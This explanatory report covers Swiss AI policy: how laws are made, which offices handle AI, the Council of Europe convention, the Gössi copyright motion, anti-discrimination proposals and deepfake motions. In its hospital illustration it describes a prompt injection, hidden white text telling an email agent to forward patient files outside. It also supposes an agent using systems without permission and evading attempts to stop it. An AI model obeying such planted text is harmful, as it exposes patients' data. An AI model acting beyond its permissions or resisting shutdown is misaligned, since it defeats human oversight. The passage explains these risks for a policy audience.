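# AI safety research and policy advocacy in Switzerland

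## Who makes AI policy and studies AI safety in Switzerland

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. In Switzerland, researchers at the two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, examine how machine-learning systems fail and how attackers exploit them. Politicians, officials and a few small policy organisations in Bern and Geneva debate which rules to adopt. The country has no general AI law. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), the government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to adapt existing laws, mostly sector by sector. It plans to publish a draft in spring 2027, shortly before Geneva hosts the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June.

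### How Swiss law comes about

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has seven members who decide jointly and each head a department. Parliament has 246 members in two chambers with equal powers. Seats in the National Council are allocated by population, while the Council of States represents the cantons, the 26 member states of the federation. The cantons also pass their own laws and run many public services, including hospitals and police forces, so cantonal rules govern much of the AI that people in Switzerland encounter.

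A federal law usually starts as a draft in a government department. The government then opens a consultation. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Consultation Procedure* (2005), the consultation lasts at least three months, and three weeks longer if it includes the period from 15 July to 15 August. The government must invite the cantons, the parties in parliament and the umbrella organisations of cities and business. Anyone else may also reply, and the authorities must evaluate and publish the replies. Replying is probably the easiest way for a think tank with few staff to take part in Swiss law-making.

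According to the official portal ch.ch, the department then revises the draft, and the Federal Council sends it to parliament with a dispatch, a report that explains the bill in detail. Both chambers must agree on the same wording. If they still differ after three rounds, a joint delegation looks for a compromise. Parliament abandons any bill that fails the final vote in either chamber. If the bill passes, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, or if eight cantons demand it, the people vote on the law.

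Passing a federal law takes between twelve months and more than ten years, according to the Federal Chancellery's estimate in Swissinfo's *How many steps does it take to pass a Swiss law?*. Some of the delay comes from the parliamentary calendar, since the chambers usually meet four times a year for three weeks and the second chamber often takes up a bill three or six months after the first. The constitution causes more of it. *Legislation in Switzerland*, by the legal scholars Höfler, Nussbaumer and Uhlmann, traces the country's legislative habits to federalism, direct democracy and the separation of powers. The first two slow a bill down because its drafters have to consult the cantons early and satisfy in advance anyone who could plausibly gather 50,000 signatures.

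The planned law on communication platforms and search engines shows how long a Swiss bill can take to reach parliament. Its consultation ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and drew 214 replies, most of them favourable, with 22 cantons in support. Even so, the Federal Council has given the responsible department until the end of June 2027 to write the dispatch, and parliament will start work only after that, according to Swissinfo's *Bundesrat will bei Social-Media-Regulierung Jugendschutz ausbauen*. An AI bill that entered consultation in spring 2027 and moved at the same speed would reach parliament around the end of 2028. In an emergency, both chambers can speed up the process by declaring a law urgent by absolute majority and putting it into force immediately for a limited time. ch.ch's *Laws in Switzerland* gives the COVID-19 Act as an example.

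Members of parliament who do not want to wait for a government draft can file a motion, which instructs the Federal Council to submit a bill or take some other step. The Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Motion* (2023), a fact sheet by parliament's staff, describes the procedure. The Federal Council first recommends acceptance or rejection, and the chamber where the motion began then votes. If that chamber accepts the motion, it goes to the other chamber, which can accept, reject or amend it. Otherwise the motion fails. As a rule, a motion binds the government only if both chambers agree, and the government must report annually on any motion it has not fulfilled after two years. A member's motion lapses if the chamber has not dealt with it within two years.

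In autumn 2026, National Council members from all six parliamentary groups filed motions demanding more ambition for the Geneva summit, as Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reported. The motions would have the government work for internationally coordinated minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable AI models. The Federal Council is willing to accept them but gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, and the National Council decides next. It can pass such motions without debate on the last day of a session, but if even one member objects, they are postponed to a later session. The Federal Council opposes a separate motion by the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura, which asks for a process towards a binding treaty on severe AI risks, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel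 ab* (2026) reported.

Both chambers still have to vote, so a formal order may come only weeks before the summit. The motions from the six groups may already have worked as political pressure. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council who backed them, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first and now speaks about the summit more ambitiously, though he is judging the effect of his own proposal.

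### Which federal offices share AI

No single ministry owns the subject. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* lists the responsibilities, and four offices carry most of them.

The Federal Office of Justice drafts the binding part of the planned AI rules, which will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM, in a different department, handles the non-binding part, which consists of talks with individual industries, guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments. It has published a survey of what federal agencies are doing in their sectors and a toolkit of ready-made text that associations and companies can use to write a code of conduct. The Directorate of International Law, in the foreign ministry, handles international AI regulation and works with the other two offices to incorporate it into Swiss law. The Federal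 Chancellery, the government's staff office, sets the rules for AI inside the federal administration and has run the administration's central contact point for AI since February 2026.

The division has drawbacks. The Chancellery's page still gives the end of 2026 as the date for the consultation, while OFCOM now gives spring 2027. The federal government also has only two million francs for the measures in its internal AI strategy and has therefore cut them from eight to six, according to *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, a note in Swiss IT Magazine. On the Chancellery's list, no office is responsible for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

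The law firm Kellerhals Carrard writes in Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) that Switzerland has no dedicated AI authority and that existing bodies apply existing law. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner oversees personal data held by companies and federal bodies, the financial regulator FINMA supervises banks and insurers, and the medicines agency Swissmedic assesses applications for authorisation that contain AI elements. In one AI case, the data protection commissioner examined how the platform X used personal data to train its Grok model and found the practice lawful because users could opt out.

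### The European Union and the Council of Europe

Swiss AI policy depends on two European organisations with confusingly similar names. The first, the European Union, has 27 member states, its own parliament and court, and laws that apply directly in all of them. One of these laws, the EU AI Act of 2024, sets duties according to risk and separate duties for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

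Switzerland is not a member of the EU, but it has many bilateral agreements with the EU on matters such as trade and the free movement of people, and through them it follows EU rules in some fields. These agreements do not cover the AI Act, but a Swiss company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with it. According to Chambers, the Swiss Association for Standardization invited comments until 30 May 2026 on a draft European standard that shows companies how to organise their quality management under the Act. The Swiss Federal Council announced in a press release, *Swiss–EU package* (2025), that it expected to send a new package of arrangements with the EU to parliament in March 2026, with proposals to involve the cantons and parliament more closely.

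The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, is older than the EU and separate from it. (The European Council and the Council of the EU are both EU institutions.) It has 46 member states, including Switzerland. It cannot legislate for its members, but they negotiate treaties, each of which binds only the states that ratify it. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which Switzerland has ratified. Another is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the Convention), adopted in 2024. As a member, Switzerland took part in negotiating the Convention, whereas it had no vote on the EU's AI Act. It signed the Convention on 27 March 2025. Signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out a treaty of this kind, and the draft law due in spring 2027 is supposed to enable ratification.

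### Three kinds of safety in one hospital inbox

In Swiss debates, "AI safety" refers to three concerns. The first is whether models are secure and robust, so that they keep behaving correctly when inputs are unusual or deliberately chosen to make them fail. The second is protecting people's rights against systems that discriminate, intrude on privacy or make decisions without explanation. The third is extreme risk, meaning large-scale harm from frontier models, such as major cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

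Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* reported that the University Hospital of Lausanne planned to begin testing Meditron, a Swiss medical language model that supports clinical decisions, in its emergency room in May 2026. A hospital could also give its email to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent would read incoming messages, look up patient records, book appointments and send replies.

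An email to a hospital's AI agent may contain white text on a white background with an instruction to forward the last fifty patient files to an outside address. A human reader would not see the text, but the agent reads it as part of the message and may obey it. This security problem is called prompt injection. A similar failure can occur without malice, for instance when a patient describes chest pain in a mixture of Portuguese and misspelt French and the agent files the message under billing. The hospital and its supplier can work on both failures with engineering, for instance by denying the agent the power to send files outside the hospital or by attacking it themselves before they switch it on. The Federal Council observes in a report on the Swiss Parliament's website that medical care already depends heavily on working IT, so the stakes are high in a hospital.

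Even if the agent withstands every attack, it may have learned to give later appointments to people who write in poor German, and those patients may never find out that a machine sorted their messages. Engineers would find no breach, because the system is working as built. The remedies are legal: a duty to tell patients, a test for discrimination, and an authority that hears complaints. Which authority is responsible depends on who owns the hospital. The federal data protection commissioner oversees private and federal bodies, while a hospital that belongs to a canton is subject to cantonal data protection rules.

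The extreme risk comes from the model underneath the agent. If it is a frontier model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, a criminal group could use the same model to attack hundreds of hospitals in one night. While doing an ordinary task, the agent might also use passwords or systems without permission, and resist or evade attempts to stop it. The hospital can limit its own exposure, but it cannot test what a model of this size can do, and it has no say in whether the developer releases it. Those decisions are up to a few companies abroad and the states that can regulate them.

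The categories overlap. The theft of a patient file is both a security failure and a breach of privacy, and an AI agent that exceeds its permissions concerns both security researchers and people who worry about loss of control. The distinction still matters in politics, because a law against discrimination does little to prevent prompt injection, and securing an agent doesn't ensure that it treats patients fairly.

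### Universities, policy organisations and company laboratories

The people who work on these problems in Switzerland belong to a fairly short list of institutions:

- ETH Zurich is the larger of the two federal technical universities and has strong research groups in machine-learning security.
- EPFL, its counterpart in Lausanne, also works on machine-learning security and coordinates the Meditron project.
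- Pour Demain, a think tank with staff in Brussels and Switzerland, works on how the EU applies its AI Act and on the 2027 summit, according to its own job notice, Pour Demain's *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*.
- The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, founded in Geneva in 2021, researches international AI governance and teaches diplomats about frontier AI, as Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes.
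- AlgorithmWatch CH, a non-governmental organisation, keeps a public atlas of automated systems in use in Switzerland.
- foraus, a foreign-policy think tank, draws its recommendations from about 1,000 members, by the count in the World Economic Forum's *foraus*.
- The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich researches Swiss and international security policy, including military technology.
- The Geneva Centre for Security Policy trains diplomats, officers and officials from many countries.
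- Company laboratories, mostly in and around Zurich, employ AI researchers for foreign firms; Chambers names Google, IBM, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies present in Switzerland.

In 2024 the two universities jointly founded the Swiss National AI Institute, which has 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028 and access to the Alps supercomputer. In 2025 the institute released Apertus, a fully open model whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), training data recipe and code are public. Besides the policy organisations, the software company Salesforce and the user association SwissAI also work with lawmakers. They support a group on AI that about 30 members of parliament formed in October 2026 to bring practical knowledge into the chambers (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026).

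These lawmakers hear four competing views of what Switzerland should do. Watson reports that Albert Rösti, the Federal Councillor in charge of the summit, wants few rules because he expects strict ones to hold back innovation, and that he would leave much of the responsibility to companies. Advocates of fundamental rights want a binding law against discriminatory and opaque systems, and they want people to be able to invoke it against companies as well as the state. A third group prioritizes extreme risks and asks for international minimum standards and independent tests for frontier models. Supporters of open, publicly built models want the country to develop systems such as Apertus that anyone can inspect and that a hospital can run on its own computers. In Inside IT, Andrey combines this aim with rules on extreme risks.

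## The case for few rules and a strong innovation base

People who want light AI regulation in Switzerland usually accept some rules. But they argue that the economy depends on research and on companies that could leave if they dislike Swiss terms, so a special AI law would risk a lot for a small gain in safety. They say existing law already covers AI because it is technology-neutral, meaning that it governs what people do whatever tool they use. They also argue that rules parliament writes early become outdated, and that a country of nine million people cannot set terms for companies the size of Google.

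Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* reported that business associations were delighted when the Federal Council chose a light approach in February 2025. Ottavia Masserini of digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation, praised the emphasis on self-regulation and minimal bureaucracy. Erich Herzog of the business federation economiesuisse said that a framework of principles provides legal clarity and can attract investors, which is an argument for having some rules. His federation also cited a consultancy's forecast that AI will boost the Swiss economy by 11% in the near future, though this is not an estimate of how much would be lost under stricter rules.

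The same camp wants the state to spend money on AI. digitalswitzerland's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Future* (2025), an outline for an action plan that Federal Councillor Albert Rösti encouraged, proposes larger AI supercomputers open to companies as well as researchers, more investment in research, and better public data. It also suggests that individual industries commit themselves to rules, and gives the media as an example. The association coordinated the plan with OFCOM and the consultancy Accenture.

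### The decision of 12 February 2025

The government took more than a year to choose its approach. In November 2023 it ordered an overview of the options, for which officials prepared three studies. One examined what the Convention and the EU AI Act would require of Switzerland, another reviewed planned changes to federal law by sector, and the third compared 20 countries.

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Convention and to change Swiss law where ratification requires it. Switzerland will not adopt a counterpart to the EU AI Act. Where possible, the legal changes will be specific to sectors such as health care and transport. Rules for all sectors will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as companies' declarations about their own conduct, will supplement the law.

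The law firm Homburger writes in *Swiss AI Regulation* that the government also wants to avoid a "Swiss finish", an extra burden on Swiss companies that their EU competitors would not face. The Convention leaves it room to do so. According to *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Bär & Karrer, the treaty does not directly bind private parties or give anyone a claim against them, so it will not affect companies until parliament amends Swiss law. How light the Swiss approach turns out to be therefore depends on a bill that the administration has not yet opened to outside comment. Homburger expected it to include stricter transparency duties, mandatory labels on AI-generated content and possibly limits on facial recognition.

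The justice department was due to have the draft ready for consultation by the end of 2026. An implementation plan for the non-binding measures was due at the same time, according to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*. The Federal Council took note of the interim results on 28 October 2026. OFCOM now schedules the consultation for spring 2027 and gives no reason for the change. Since a consultation lasts at least three months, this one may still be open when ministers arrive in Geneva in June.

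That day OFCOM published its survey of the federal agencies and its guide to codes of conduct, neither of which obliges companies to do anything. The survey covers current and planned work in areas such as transport, energy, health and the media. The guide offers text at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for agreeing on a code.

### Rösti's position

Rösti heads the department for the environment, transport, energy and communications, which includes OFCOM. In July 2026, the day after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, he told the media in Geneva that the UN's task was to present a minimal regulation of AI, according to the news outlet cash. He said the industry should introduce a system that certifies companies for good practice. He wanted concrete results from the summit and hoped it would present Switzerland as a place for innovation. He said he would regret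 it if the focus at the end was on the risks of AI.

He said that the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI capacity between them, and that the Americans will not wait for Swiss recommendations and then follow them. But he claimed that Switzerland has considerable influence in business and research.

Rösti has also acknowledged the risks. When he chaired a meeting of the government's digital advisory board in February 2026, he called transparency and traceability key to public confidence and said that the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer. When the government announced the summit's motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in August, Rösti said it should also cover AI's potentially negative sides, cash.ch reported. In his reported remarks, he did not specify who would issue certificates under the certification system, what a company would have to prove, or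 what would happen to one that failed.

### Technology-neutral law and rules that age

Swiss lawmakers usually write laws that do not name a technology. Mondaq's *Switzerland sets its course on AI legislation* describes the February 2025 decision as a continuation of this approach. One advantage is that regulators do not have to wait for parliament to pass a law on language models. The data protection commissioner could use existing law to examine how X trained its Grok model, and the financial regulator can question a bank about an AI system as it would about any other system.

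The government's own legal study, however, only partly supports the premise. According to Homburger's summary, existing law would allow Switzerland to implement some of the Convention, but it has gaps in transparency, in assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and in control mechanisms. For example, a patient who does not know that a machine sorted her email cannot use anti-discrimination law, even if that law is worded neutrally.

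Copyright shows a different weakness of neutral laws, which can apply to a new technology and still leave people unsure for years about what they require. Whether Swiss copyright law covers the training of AI models is still disputed, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *FAQ KI und Urheberrecht*. On one reading, a developer who copies a newspaper article into a training set reproduces it and needs permission. On another, the copying is irrelevant to copyright because no one ends up enjoying the article as a work. Swiss law also has an exception for text and data mining in scientific research, but parliament did not have AI training in mind when it passed the exception, and the courts will have to decide whether it applies. This uncertainty harms AI developers as well as publishers.

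The worry that early rules will become outdated is stronger in Switzerland than in most countries, because parliament has to follow much the same slow procedure to amend a law as to pass one. If it regulated today's chatbots in detail in 2027, it might still be amending the law after people had stopped using those chatbots. But the slow procedure also makes waiting risky, because harm may continue for several years if the government starts drafting a law only once the evidence of harm is clear.

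How quickly a rule becomes outdated probably depends more on what it regulates than on when parliament passes it. A duty to tell people that a machine made a decision about them should remain relevant through several generations of models, while a list of forbidden techniques might be obsolete before the next one. The Federal Council partly reflects this in its plan to put general duties into law and leave details to sectors and industry standards.

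### What a small market can demand

Switzerland's planned law on communication platforms and search engines is the best test of whether a small state can regulate large foreign companies. At first, a delay seemed to confirm that a small state cannot. The Federal Council was due to adopt the draft in 2024 but held it back during the tariff dispute with the United States to avoid giving the Trump administration a target, according to *Plattformgesetz* in the trade publication Persönlich.

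The government went ahead anyway. The bill covers very large services such as Google, Facebook and YouTube, and PCtipp's *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen* reports that it includes AI search engines. Platforms would have to give users a simple way to report content they think is illegal. After the consultation, the Federal Council added duties to assess and reduce risks to minors, and a ban on showing them advertising based on profiles of their behaviour. Swissinfo reported that the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party (SVP) oppose the bill. Rösti belongs to the SVP, but his department is writing the dispatch. Parliament could still reject the bill, but the government evidently no longer believes that size rules out binding duties.

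Switzerland's small market is a good reason not to invent its own rules, but it is no reason to reject rules that a larger market already imposes. A company that has built a procedure for EU customers can offer it to Swiss ones at little extra cost. Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at the firm MLL Legal, advised Switzerland in Swissinfo to adopt a general framework close to the EU AI Act, because Swiss companies active in the EU must comply with that act anyway. Like Rösti, he starts from the fact that Switzerland is small, but he argues for more regulation.

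### The Gössi motion

In December 2024 Petra Gössi, an FDP member of the Council of States, filed a motion to protect journalism and other copyrighted works from AI companies. *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), a report by the National Council's committee for science, education and culture (WBK-N), reproduces her text. The motion would require providers of generative AI to get the rights holder's consent to read, process and re-offer such works. Providers could not rely on exceptions in copyright law, such as those for private use or research. Swiss law would apply, and Swiss courts would have jurisdiction, whenever a provider offered the content in Switzerland.

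Gössi argued that foreign AI services train their models on Swiss articles without permission, get around paywalls and give users the reworded content as answers. This takes readers away from the newspapers whose reporting the services depend on. The Federal Council recommended adopting her motion on 19 February 2025, one week after it had chosen light regulation, and the Council of States adopted it in March.

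Resistance to Gössi's motion grew before the National Council dealt with it. In the summer, researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL emailed members of parliament to warn of a "too strict Swiss island solution", according to the magazine Beobachter, which obtained the message. They wrote that the motion went too far and endangered Switzerland's competitive advantage, and they offered their expertise to help find a solution. Homburger's *Copyright in the Age of AI* explained that developers need so much text to train a model that they could not obtain consent from every rights holder, so the motion would have made training in Switzerland effectively impossible. The industry association Swico recommended in its *Sessionsempfehlungen Herbstsession 2025* that the National Council hold hearings and reject the existing wording.

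Carmen Walker Späh, the member of Zurich's cantonal government responsible for the economy, also lobbied. Beobachter's *Wie die Zürcher Regierung den US-Techgiganten Meta hofiert* reported, based on internal emails and a file note, that she personally approached members of parliament from Zurich before the committee met. She told them that the rule would seriously harm the canton as a global AI hub and that it gave too much weight to media companies. Meta asked her for an appointment the day the committee met, and two weeks later she received two of its representatives in her department.

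The committee heard business, research, media and cultural representatives on 5 September 2025 and then voted 18 to 6, with one abstention, to keep the aim and delete Gössi's three instructions. Beobachter attributes the change to the canton's concerns and writes that the committee wanted to preserve the freedom of technology companies. In its report, the committee complained more generally of too little room for manoeuvre, and the later summary of the National Council's debate shows that this meant room for the Federal Council. Researchers, lawyers and an industry association all objected to the same text, so it is hard to tell how much Walker Späh's intervention changed.

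The National Council adopted the shortened motion on 16 September by 121 votes to 66, with 8 abstentions. It still demands comprehensive protection for copyrighted works, but adds that Switzerland must not suffer a competitive disadvantage in AI research, development or commercialisation. The Council of States' committee backed the new version unanimously in October. According to WBK-S's *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), the committee expected the government to borrow from solutions abroad to avoid a Swiss finish. The Swiss Federal Chancellery now refers to the motion as adopted. The government itself has to reconcile copyright protection with the demand for competitiveness.

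The National Council's committee thought the most promising option was a collective scheme that would include rights holders automatically unless they opted out, though some members had reservations about the role of collecting societies. Suisseculture, the umbrella organisation of cultural associations, had supported Gössi's motion and believes that licences and payments could accommodate science and business too, according to Schweizer Musikzeitung's *Suisseculture sees a need for action on AI*. Authors would first have to find out whether a developer had used their work, which the federal intellectual property institute, IGE, describes as almost impossible. Rights holders therefore want a duty to disclose training data, like the one in the EU AI Act.

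### Who could leave

The fear that companies would leave was central to this dispute. Homburger, a firm that advises businesses, warned that research institutions and companies might move abroad and that providers might stop offering AI applications in Switzerland. It names no company that had announced either step. The forecast is plausible for model training, because a company with offices in several countries can train wherever the law is most convenient.

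Universities cannot relocate to avoid a rule, as companies can. ETH Zurich and EPFL helped to build Apertus in Switzerland, and a strict consent rule would presumably have affected a public model like this as much as a commercial one. The researchers' email is therefore more persuasive than a company's threat to relocate, because the researchers would have had to live with the rule, while a foreign competitor that trained its models abroad would have been affected only when selling to Swiss customers.

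The threat to leave is a much weaker argument against rules on how organisations use AI. A cantonal hospital cannot move abroad to avoid telling its patients about an AI agent, and a supplier that wants the hospital's business has to help it comply. A provider could withdraw its product from Switzerland, but it would lose the Swiss revenue and gain little if the EU required the same of it. The planned bill concentrates on transparency, non-discrimination and supervision, so most of it will probably apply to the use of AI. The case for few rules is therefore weaker against this bill than it was against Gössi's original text.

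### The parliamentary AI group

Many members of parliament will vote on these questions without having worked with the technology. The parliamentary group on AI that formed in October 2026 wants to change that. Its president, Dominik Blunschy, who represents Schwyz in the National Council for the Centre party, says parliament must understand how AI works before it decides on rules. PCtipp's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* reports that the group plans its first event for the winter session of 2026, followed by about two a year, as well as visits to companies and institutions.

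Its backers, Salesforce and swissAI, are supposed to contribute expertise, topics and practical examples. The agency Farner Consulting runs its secretariat. The backers have no vote, and the parliamentary members set the political direction. Other companies and associations can join as backers, so a civil society organisation could too. Still, those who choose the examples influence what lawmakers regard as the normal use of AI, and a company that sells AI software is unlikely to suggest an event about its product's failures. The Swiss AI researcher Angela Müller makes a broader accusation in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, an interview with Heimann, where she attributes the country's delay in regulating AI to intensive lobbying.

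### Voluntary measures and enforcement

The main objection to the Federal Council's approach is that no one can enforce a voluntary commitment. A code of conduct binds only the companies that adopt it, and careless companies have the least reason to adopt one. If the hospital's AI agent gives later appointments to patients who write in poor German, a code that its supplier signed may embarrass the supplier, but it doesn't give the patients an authority to complain to or a right to compensation. Swissinfo reported that AlgorithmWatch called the government's strategy a step in the right direction but "timid and not very far-sighted".

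Supporters reply that voluntary measures are faster. Legislation usually takes several years, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) notes in its account of the board's February 2026 meeting, so it makes sense to begin with measures that can start soon. Participants at the meeting discussed self-regulation in the media and energy industries and broadly welcomed combining law with voluntary measures.

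So far the speed is unimpressive. More than 20 months passed between the decision of February 2025 and the guide to codes of conduct, and the guide only helps associations write codes, which they must then adopt. The reply also doesn't address enforcement once a code exists. A better answer would be co-regulation, in which an industry writes detailed rules and a public authority checks that companies follow them. Mondaq lists this among the models that Switzerland planned to evaluate. It would keep the flexibility that business wants and give patients somewhere to complain, provided that the authority could examine systems and impose penalties. The draft due in spring 2027 is supposed to contain rules on supervision. If these turn out to be weak, supervision will fall to the voluntary codes, which have no means of providing it.

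## The case for rules that protect fundamental rights

People who put fundamental rights first see this lack of supervision as the main fault in the government's plan. They argue that software already helps employers, banks and public authorities make decisions about people. Angela Müller, executive director of AlgorithmWatch CH, and Estelle Pannatier, its senior policy manager, write in *Which AI do we want?* that "we do not want to have to rely on the discretion of tech companies".

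AlgorithmWatch CH published its full programme, *Welche KI wollen wir?* (2024), three months before the Federal Council's decision of February 2025. The two sides agree on several points. AlgorithmWatch CH doubts that a single AI law is the right way to reach its goals. It prefers targeted changes in several areas of law, technology-neutral where possible, and urged Switzerland to sign and ratify the Convention. The two sides disagree about how strict the changes should be, whether they should bind private companies, and who should enforce them. AlgorithmWatch CH wants parliament to write the duties into law and not leave too much to industry standards, because it considers standard-setting opaque and dominated by industry.

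### The rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman with a Kosovan surname applies for an accounting job at an insurance company in Zurich. Software scores all 300 applications. A recruiter looks at each file, sees the score beside the name, and sends her a standard rejection letter.

The insurer does not have to tell her about the score. Under the Data Protection Act, a company must inform people only if a decision rests exclusively on automated processing, and here a recruiter made the decision. She can still ask the insurer what personal data it holds about her, but she would need a reason to suspect something. The right to learn the logic behind a decision also applies only to fully automated decisions. *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025), by the federal commissions for women's issues (EKF) and against racism (EKR), describes these limits. The commissions want to extend both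 rights to decisions that software makes in substantial part, since the risk of discrimination does not depend on how much of the process is automated.

If she does find out and suspects that her surname counted against her, the law may still not clearly protect her. The law professors Nadja Braun Binder and Florent Thouvenin, who examined Swiss law for the commissions, found large gaps in its protection against discrimination, above all against racist discrimination by private parties. Separate acts cover sex and disability discrimination, but no general act covers other grounds. The applicant could argue that the insurer violated her personality rights under Article 28 of the Civil Code. Some legal scholars have long read the article this way, and the commissions urge the courts to follow them. Technology-neutral law is little help to her, because if the law doesn't clearly ban racist selection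 by a private employer, it doesn't clearly ban it when the employer uses software to select applicants.

She would also struggle to prove her case. She knows of one rejection, but the insurer holds the scores of the other 299 applicants, which would show any pattern. The commissions therefore propose a general anti-discrimination act under which she would only have to make discrimination plausible, and the insurer would then have to disprove it. Proceedings would normally be free, and specialised organisations could sue. AlgorithmWatch CH makes similar demands and also wants companies to assess the effects of such systems. In September 2024 it handed the government an appeal for better protection against algorithmic discrimination, backed by 45 organisations and members of parliament from six parties.

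An impact assessment could reveal the problem before anyone applied, and the government's own legal study identified such assessments as one of the gaps in Swiss law. But to check whether the software marks down applicants with foreign surnames, the insurer may need sensitive data on their origins. The commissions ask lawmakers to clarify how companies can run such tests without breaking data protection law.

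Human recruiters discriminate too, and usually leave no scores for a court to examine. If strict duties applied only to software, employers might return to unrecorded human judgement. A general anti-discrimination act would avoid this by covering both, but it would also apply to landlords and shops that use no AI, which makes it a far larger political project than the planned AI bill. As a smaller step, the commissions also suggest adding a principle to the Data Protection Act that no one may suffer discrimination through the processing of their personal data. They consider this relatively easy to legislate, and the data protection commissioner could enforce it without waiting for a complaint. Of their proposals, this one probably has the best chance of getting into the AI bill.

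### What public authorities would have to disclose

A taxpayer cannot choose another tax office the way a job applicant can try another employer. The constitution already requires public authorities to respect fundamental rights, so the gap in the public sector is largely a lack of information. Müller said in an interview with the EKF (2024) that how and where organisations use algorithmic systems is often a black box. AlgorithmWatch CH's atlas of systems can only partly make up for this, because a non-governmental organisation has to find out what authorities could simply publish.

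AlgorithmWatch CH wants authorities to set conditions when they buy or develop an algorithmic system, to assess its effects whenever it makes or helps make decisions, and to enter it in a public register. The entry would list the system's purpose, its model, the people responsible and the assessment results. Anyone affected by a decision would be told that an algorithm had contributed to it, and would have a right to the reasons and to the information needed to appeal.

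The EKF and the EKR support a register of AI systems used by the federal administration, especially those that pose higher risks to fundamental rights. A federal register would not include a cantonal hospital's email agent, so the cantons would have to keep their own. The commissions also say that authorities should in principle use only AI systems whose reasoning the official, the person affected and the appeal body can all follow. They derive this from the constitutional right to be heard. Taken literally, the rule would probably keep large language models out of most administrative decisions, since even their developers cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer.

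AlgorithmWatch CH considers disclosure insufficient for a few uses and demands bans on them, which it calls a last resort. It would prohibit biometric identification in publicly accessible places, live or from recordings, as well as social scoring and some forms of predictive policing. Emotion recognition would remain legal only for narrow purposes, such as helping people with disabilities. The bans would also cover sales and exports, so they would affect Swiss companies whose customers are all abroad.

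### Supervision and corporate power

No Swiss authority supervises AI as such. The EKF and the EKR point out that the Convention requires independent oversight bodies. They want these bodies to have enough money and staff, and a permanent advisory board drawn from science and civil society. Digitale Gesellschaft (2026), a digital rights association, proposes a supervisory body for automated decision systems, along with risk categories, duties of care and sanctions. Expanding the data protection commissioner's mandate would be quicker than creating a new authority. It would work well for the insurer's ranking software, but less well for a system that harms people without using their personal data.

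The demand to limit corporate power is the furthest from the government's plans. AlgorithmWatch CH objects that a few large companies control the AI supply chain, from computing infrastructure to the finished model. It wants Switzerland to consider adding rules to competition law that would stop dominant companies from favouring their own products. It also wants public support for open standards and non-profit infrastructure, and a requirement that companies check working conditions and environmental damage along their supply chains.

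Switzerland's small market is a greater handicap in competition policy than in other areas, because a Swiss rule alone would hardly change how Google or Microsoft organises its business. Public purchasing is more promising. A canton that buys software for its hospitals can insist on fair contracts and open standards without waiting for the federal government.

### The motion on sexualised deepfakes

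In May 2025 the National Council voted 111 to 70 against a motion by the Green member Raphaël Mahaim to regulate deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or recordings faked with AI. Only the left and the Green Liberals supported it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland rejects deepfake regulation*. Mahaim wanted to require labels on deepfakes to prevent large-scale deception while leaving room for satire and art. Albert Rösti replied for the government that parliament could wait for the planned AI bill and that minimal regulation seemed appropriate, according to datenrecht.ch.

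In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of the US company xAI, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Many of the images spread on X. Mahaim then filed a narrower motion, which Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026) describes. Before releasing a generative AI application, a provider would have to assess the risk that people could use it to create sexualised deepfakes and, if it could produce them, prevent this. An oversight body would check the assessments and safeguards and could impose sanctions. Mahaim argued that prosecution is not enough, because people can make and spread such images faster than anyone can remove them.

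The Federal Council backed the motion without giving reasons, according to *Deepfake-Schutz*, a report in the trade publication Persönlich. The National Council adopted it in June 2026 without opposition. Beat Jans, the justice minister, referred to the planned ratification of the Convention. The motion then went to the Council of States, which had not yet decided when Netzwoche reported the vote.

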